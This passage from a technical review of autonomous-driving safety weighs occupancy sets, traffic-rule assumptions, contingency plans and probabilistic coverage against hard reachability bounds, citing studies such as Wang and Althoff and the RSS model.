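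| Occupancy sets | Yes | 100%, 100%, 100% | 85.6, 70.1, 72.2 | 25.9%, 26.9%, 25.8% |

Without traffic rules, switching to occupancy sets eliminated the collisions and reduced the distance by 1%, 5% and 12%. Adding the rules reduced it by another 25%, 21% and 16%, more than the sets had. Lin and colleagues explain that most runs started with the car too close to the one ahead, so it had to spend the first few steps braking. This braking takes up a large share of a 6-second run.

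The sets also made the car brake hard unnecessarily more often, a drawback that the distance doesn't reflect. In the first setting, without traffic rules in the check, the car complied with the rule against such braking for only 16.2 of 30 steps when it used the sets, compared with 21.7 when it used the most likely prediction.

Three details limit how far the measured conservatism of the sets generalises. The distances leave out runs that ended in a collision, which were more common with the most likely prediction. The set-based check looked only 1.6 seconds ahead, compared with 3 seconds for the other. At the assumed maximum acceleration of 12 metres per second squared, another car's position can spread by 15 metres in either direction in 1.6 seconds, but by 54 metres in 3 seconds, so a longer look ahead would probably have made the set-based method more conservative. The 30 runs per setting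 are three repetitions of ten starting situations, so 90 runs without a collision are weaker evidence than 90 independent ones.

The check also encloses the controlled car's own reachable states, which makes it more lenient, whereas enclosing other cars' positions makes it stricter. If an over-approximation of all the safe paths is empty, no safe path exists, but if it isn't empty, it may still contain only states that the car can't safely reach. Wang and Althoff confirm that a safe path exists by finding an actual trajectory inside the set.

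Predicting other vehicles' motion matters just as much at small scale. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) protect a one-tenth-scale race car, the F1/10, with a *simplex architecture*. This safety filter switches to a safety controller when the car's reachable set touches an obstacle or an opponent's predicted set. They tested it in simulation and on hardware with machine-learning, path-tracking and gap-following controllers, and varied the speed, number of opponents and amount of uncertainty.

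Musau and colleagues predict an opponent's position by assuming that it keeps its speed and direction for a short time. This keeps the sets small enough for racing, but the guarantee no longer covers an opponent that brakes. An opponent that brakes at 4 metres per second squared for one second ends up 2 metres behind its predicted position, which is several times the length of these small cars.

### Ways to reduce caution

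Assuming that other road users obey traffic law removes whole regions from the predicted sets. For example, *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) allows each other car only one lane change within the prediction horizon, so the predicted set for a car in the left lane of three excludes the right lane.

As with the keep-right rule in Leurent's highway scenes, the guarantee doesn't cover drivers who break the law. Lin and colleagues left the traffic rules out of their tests on recorded urban driving because earlier work had shown that many of the recorded drivers violated them. Wang and Althoff drop an assumption about a vehicle once they detect that it has broken it. This helps with a driver who is speeding steadily, but a driver who swerves across a solid line may do so too late for the car to react. The 11.5% of scenarios that ended in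 a collision caused by someone else also show how little "legally safe" can mean to a passenger. (The recorded cars could not react to the controlled car, which probably raised that figure.)

*Conditioning predictions on our own plan* removes futures in which others ignore our car. Suppose our car moves into a lane at 20 metres per second in front of a car travelling at 25. If the other driver never reacts, they will eventually close any gap. If they brake at 2 metres per second squared after one second, a gap of 11.25 metres is enough (it shrinks by 5 metres before they brake and 6.25 while they brake). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a similar case to argue that a car that never makes anyone adjust would block traffic.

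This approach assumes that the other driver has seen us and is willing to brake. A planner that optimises against such a model will tend to choose the plans that depend most on this assumption, which is the model exploitation described at the start. Leurent's interval planner also predicts reactions, but it does so over a range of driver parameters, so it can't rely on the most cooperative driver in the range, though it can still fail if the real driver isn't looking.

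A *contingency plan* keeps the same set of models but lets the car choose later. In the earlier example, where the car ahead would pull over to one side or the other, the car behind could guarantee 1.33 with a fixed plan, but 1.7 if it could see which side was free before choosing. How long a car can wait depends on its brakes. At 20 metres per second and 60 metres from a crossing, a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared can wait half a second before it must start braking, while one that brakes at 8 can wait 1.75 seconds. Waiting helps only if the other driver's intention becomes visible within that time.

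*Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning* tests a simpler version at a simulated intersection. A fast policy got through in 49.6% of tests and a slower fallback policy in 88.5%, but the fallback's average score was lower (−1.50 against −1.20). A controller that simulated both policies and switched to the one less likely to crash succeeded in 89.0% of tests with a score of −1.38, closing 40% of the score gap without lowering the success rate. Better training raised the fallback's success rate to 95.4%. The controller estimates risk from sampled driver behaviour, so none of these plans is guaranteed to be safe.

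*Narrowing the parameter set with data* removes models that the measurements contradict, at a confidence level that the designer chooses. In the RSS example, learning that our own brakes can always deliver 6 metres per second squared instead of 4 shortens the distance from 56.5 to 36.3 metres. Learning that the front car can't brake harder than 6 instead of 8 shortens it only to 48.2 metres. The first fact is also much easier to learn, because a car can test its own brakes but can learn almost nothing from normal driving about how hard the car in front could brake.

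Data about the road can help with both cars at once. Suppose both can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road, while on a wet road our car is sure of only 4 m/s² and the front car can manage at most 5 m/s². The required distance is 26.25 metres on the dry road and 41.5 metres on the wet one. A rule that uses a separate range for each car combines our braking on a wet road with the front car's braking on a dry one, and so requires 56.5 metres. A rule that assumes the same road condition for both cars requires at most 41.5 metres, which is 15 metres less, even when our car doesn't know whether the road is wet.

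However, a narrow set around the wrong value is dangerous. In the friction simulations by Sahin and colleagues, an error of 0.30 in either direction made about 90% of runs leave the track. The measurement also has to stay valid. A driver who has been attentive for ten minutes may look at a phone in the eleventh, and earlier data cannot rule that out.

*Probabilistic sets* leave out unlikely behaviour. If the error in another car's predicted position after 2 seconds is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre, a 99% interval extends 2.6 metres in each direction. A hard bound that allows accelerations of up to 8 metres per second squared extends 16 metres in each direction. The smaller set leaves room for many more manoeuvres, but its coverage must hold in the situations the car encounters.

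Even when a prediction set achieves its stated coverage, that coverage may be too low. With one prediction per second for one other car, 99% coverage means an average of 36 misses per hour. If one miss in a thousand led to a collision, the car would collide about once every 28 hours of driving. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* offers a sensible compromise, using probabilities to choose the normal plan and worst-case sets to check the fail-safe trajectory. The car can then drive less conservatively, as long as the fail-safe trajectory remains available.

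### Are hard bounds worth the effort?

The best argument for hard bounds is that testing can't establish very low accident rates. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and aim for one per billion. Showing this by test driving would take about 30 billion miles, and they argue that it would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software. Even that distance would prove little, because a car with exactly one fatal accident per billion hours has about a 37% chance of having none in a billion hours.

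They don't think simulation solves this. A simulator may predict the accident rate of one policy correctly and still be wrong about the next, if the new policy confuses human drivers in a way the simulator doesn't model. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, including those no test reached. Engineers can also see from the proof exactly which assumptions they need to check.

The counterargument is that those assumptions are often the main source of risk. Wang and Althoff compared their occupancy sets with an earlier method of Wang's, which assumed as its worst case that every car ahead brakes as hard as it can. This was adequate for predictions of 0.4 seconds, but at 1 second it missed a car that changed lanes. A tighter calculation of the braking distance would not have helped, because the method did not account for lane changes. As the planning horizon grew, the older method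 more often caused the vehicle to collide or leave the road, which never happened with occupancy sets.

The model of the car can also be wrong. In track tests by Sahin and colleagues, the measured acceleration limits differed from the model's by up to 3.2 m/s² in some directions. The car still stayed inside the corridor, but a proof based on that model would not have explained why.

Hard bounds seem most worthwhile where physics dominates and engineers can measure the few parameters that matter, as with stopping distances. In those cases, choosing the parameters well should come before refining the shape of the set. Wang and Althoff's simplified safe set gives up about 8% of its area, whereas changing the assumed braking strength from 4 to 8 m/s² more than halves the RSS distance. At a busy junction, the main unknown is what other people will decide to do, and a tight enclosure is of little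 use if it assumes the wrong set of decisions. A useful first step there would be to replay recorded traffic and count how often real drivers leave their predicted sets. This takes much less work than building a tighter enclosure, and it would show whether the sets are too large, too small or in the wrong place.
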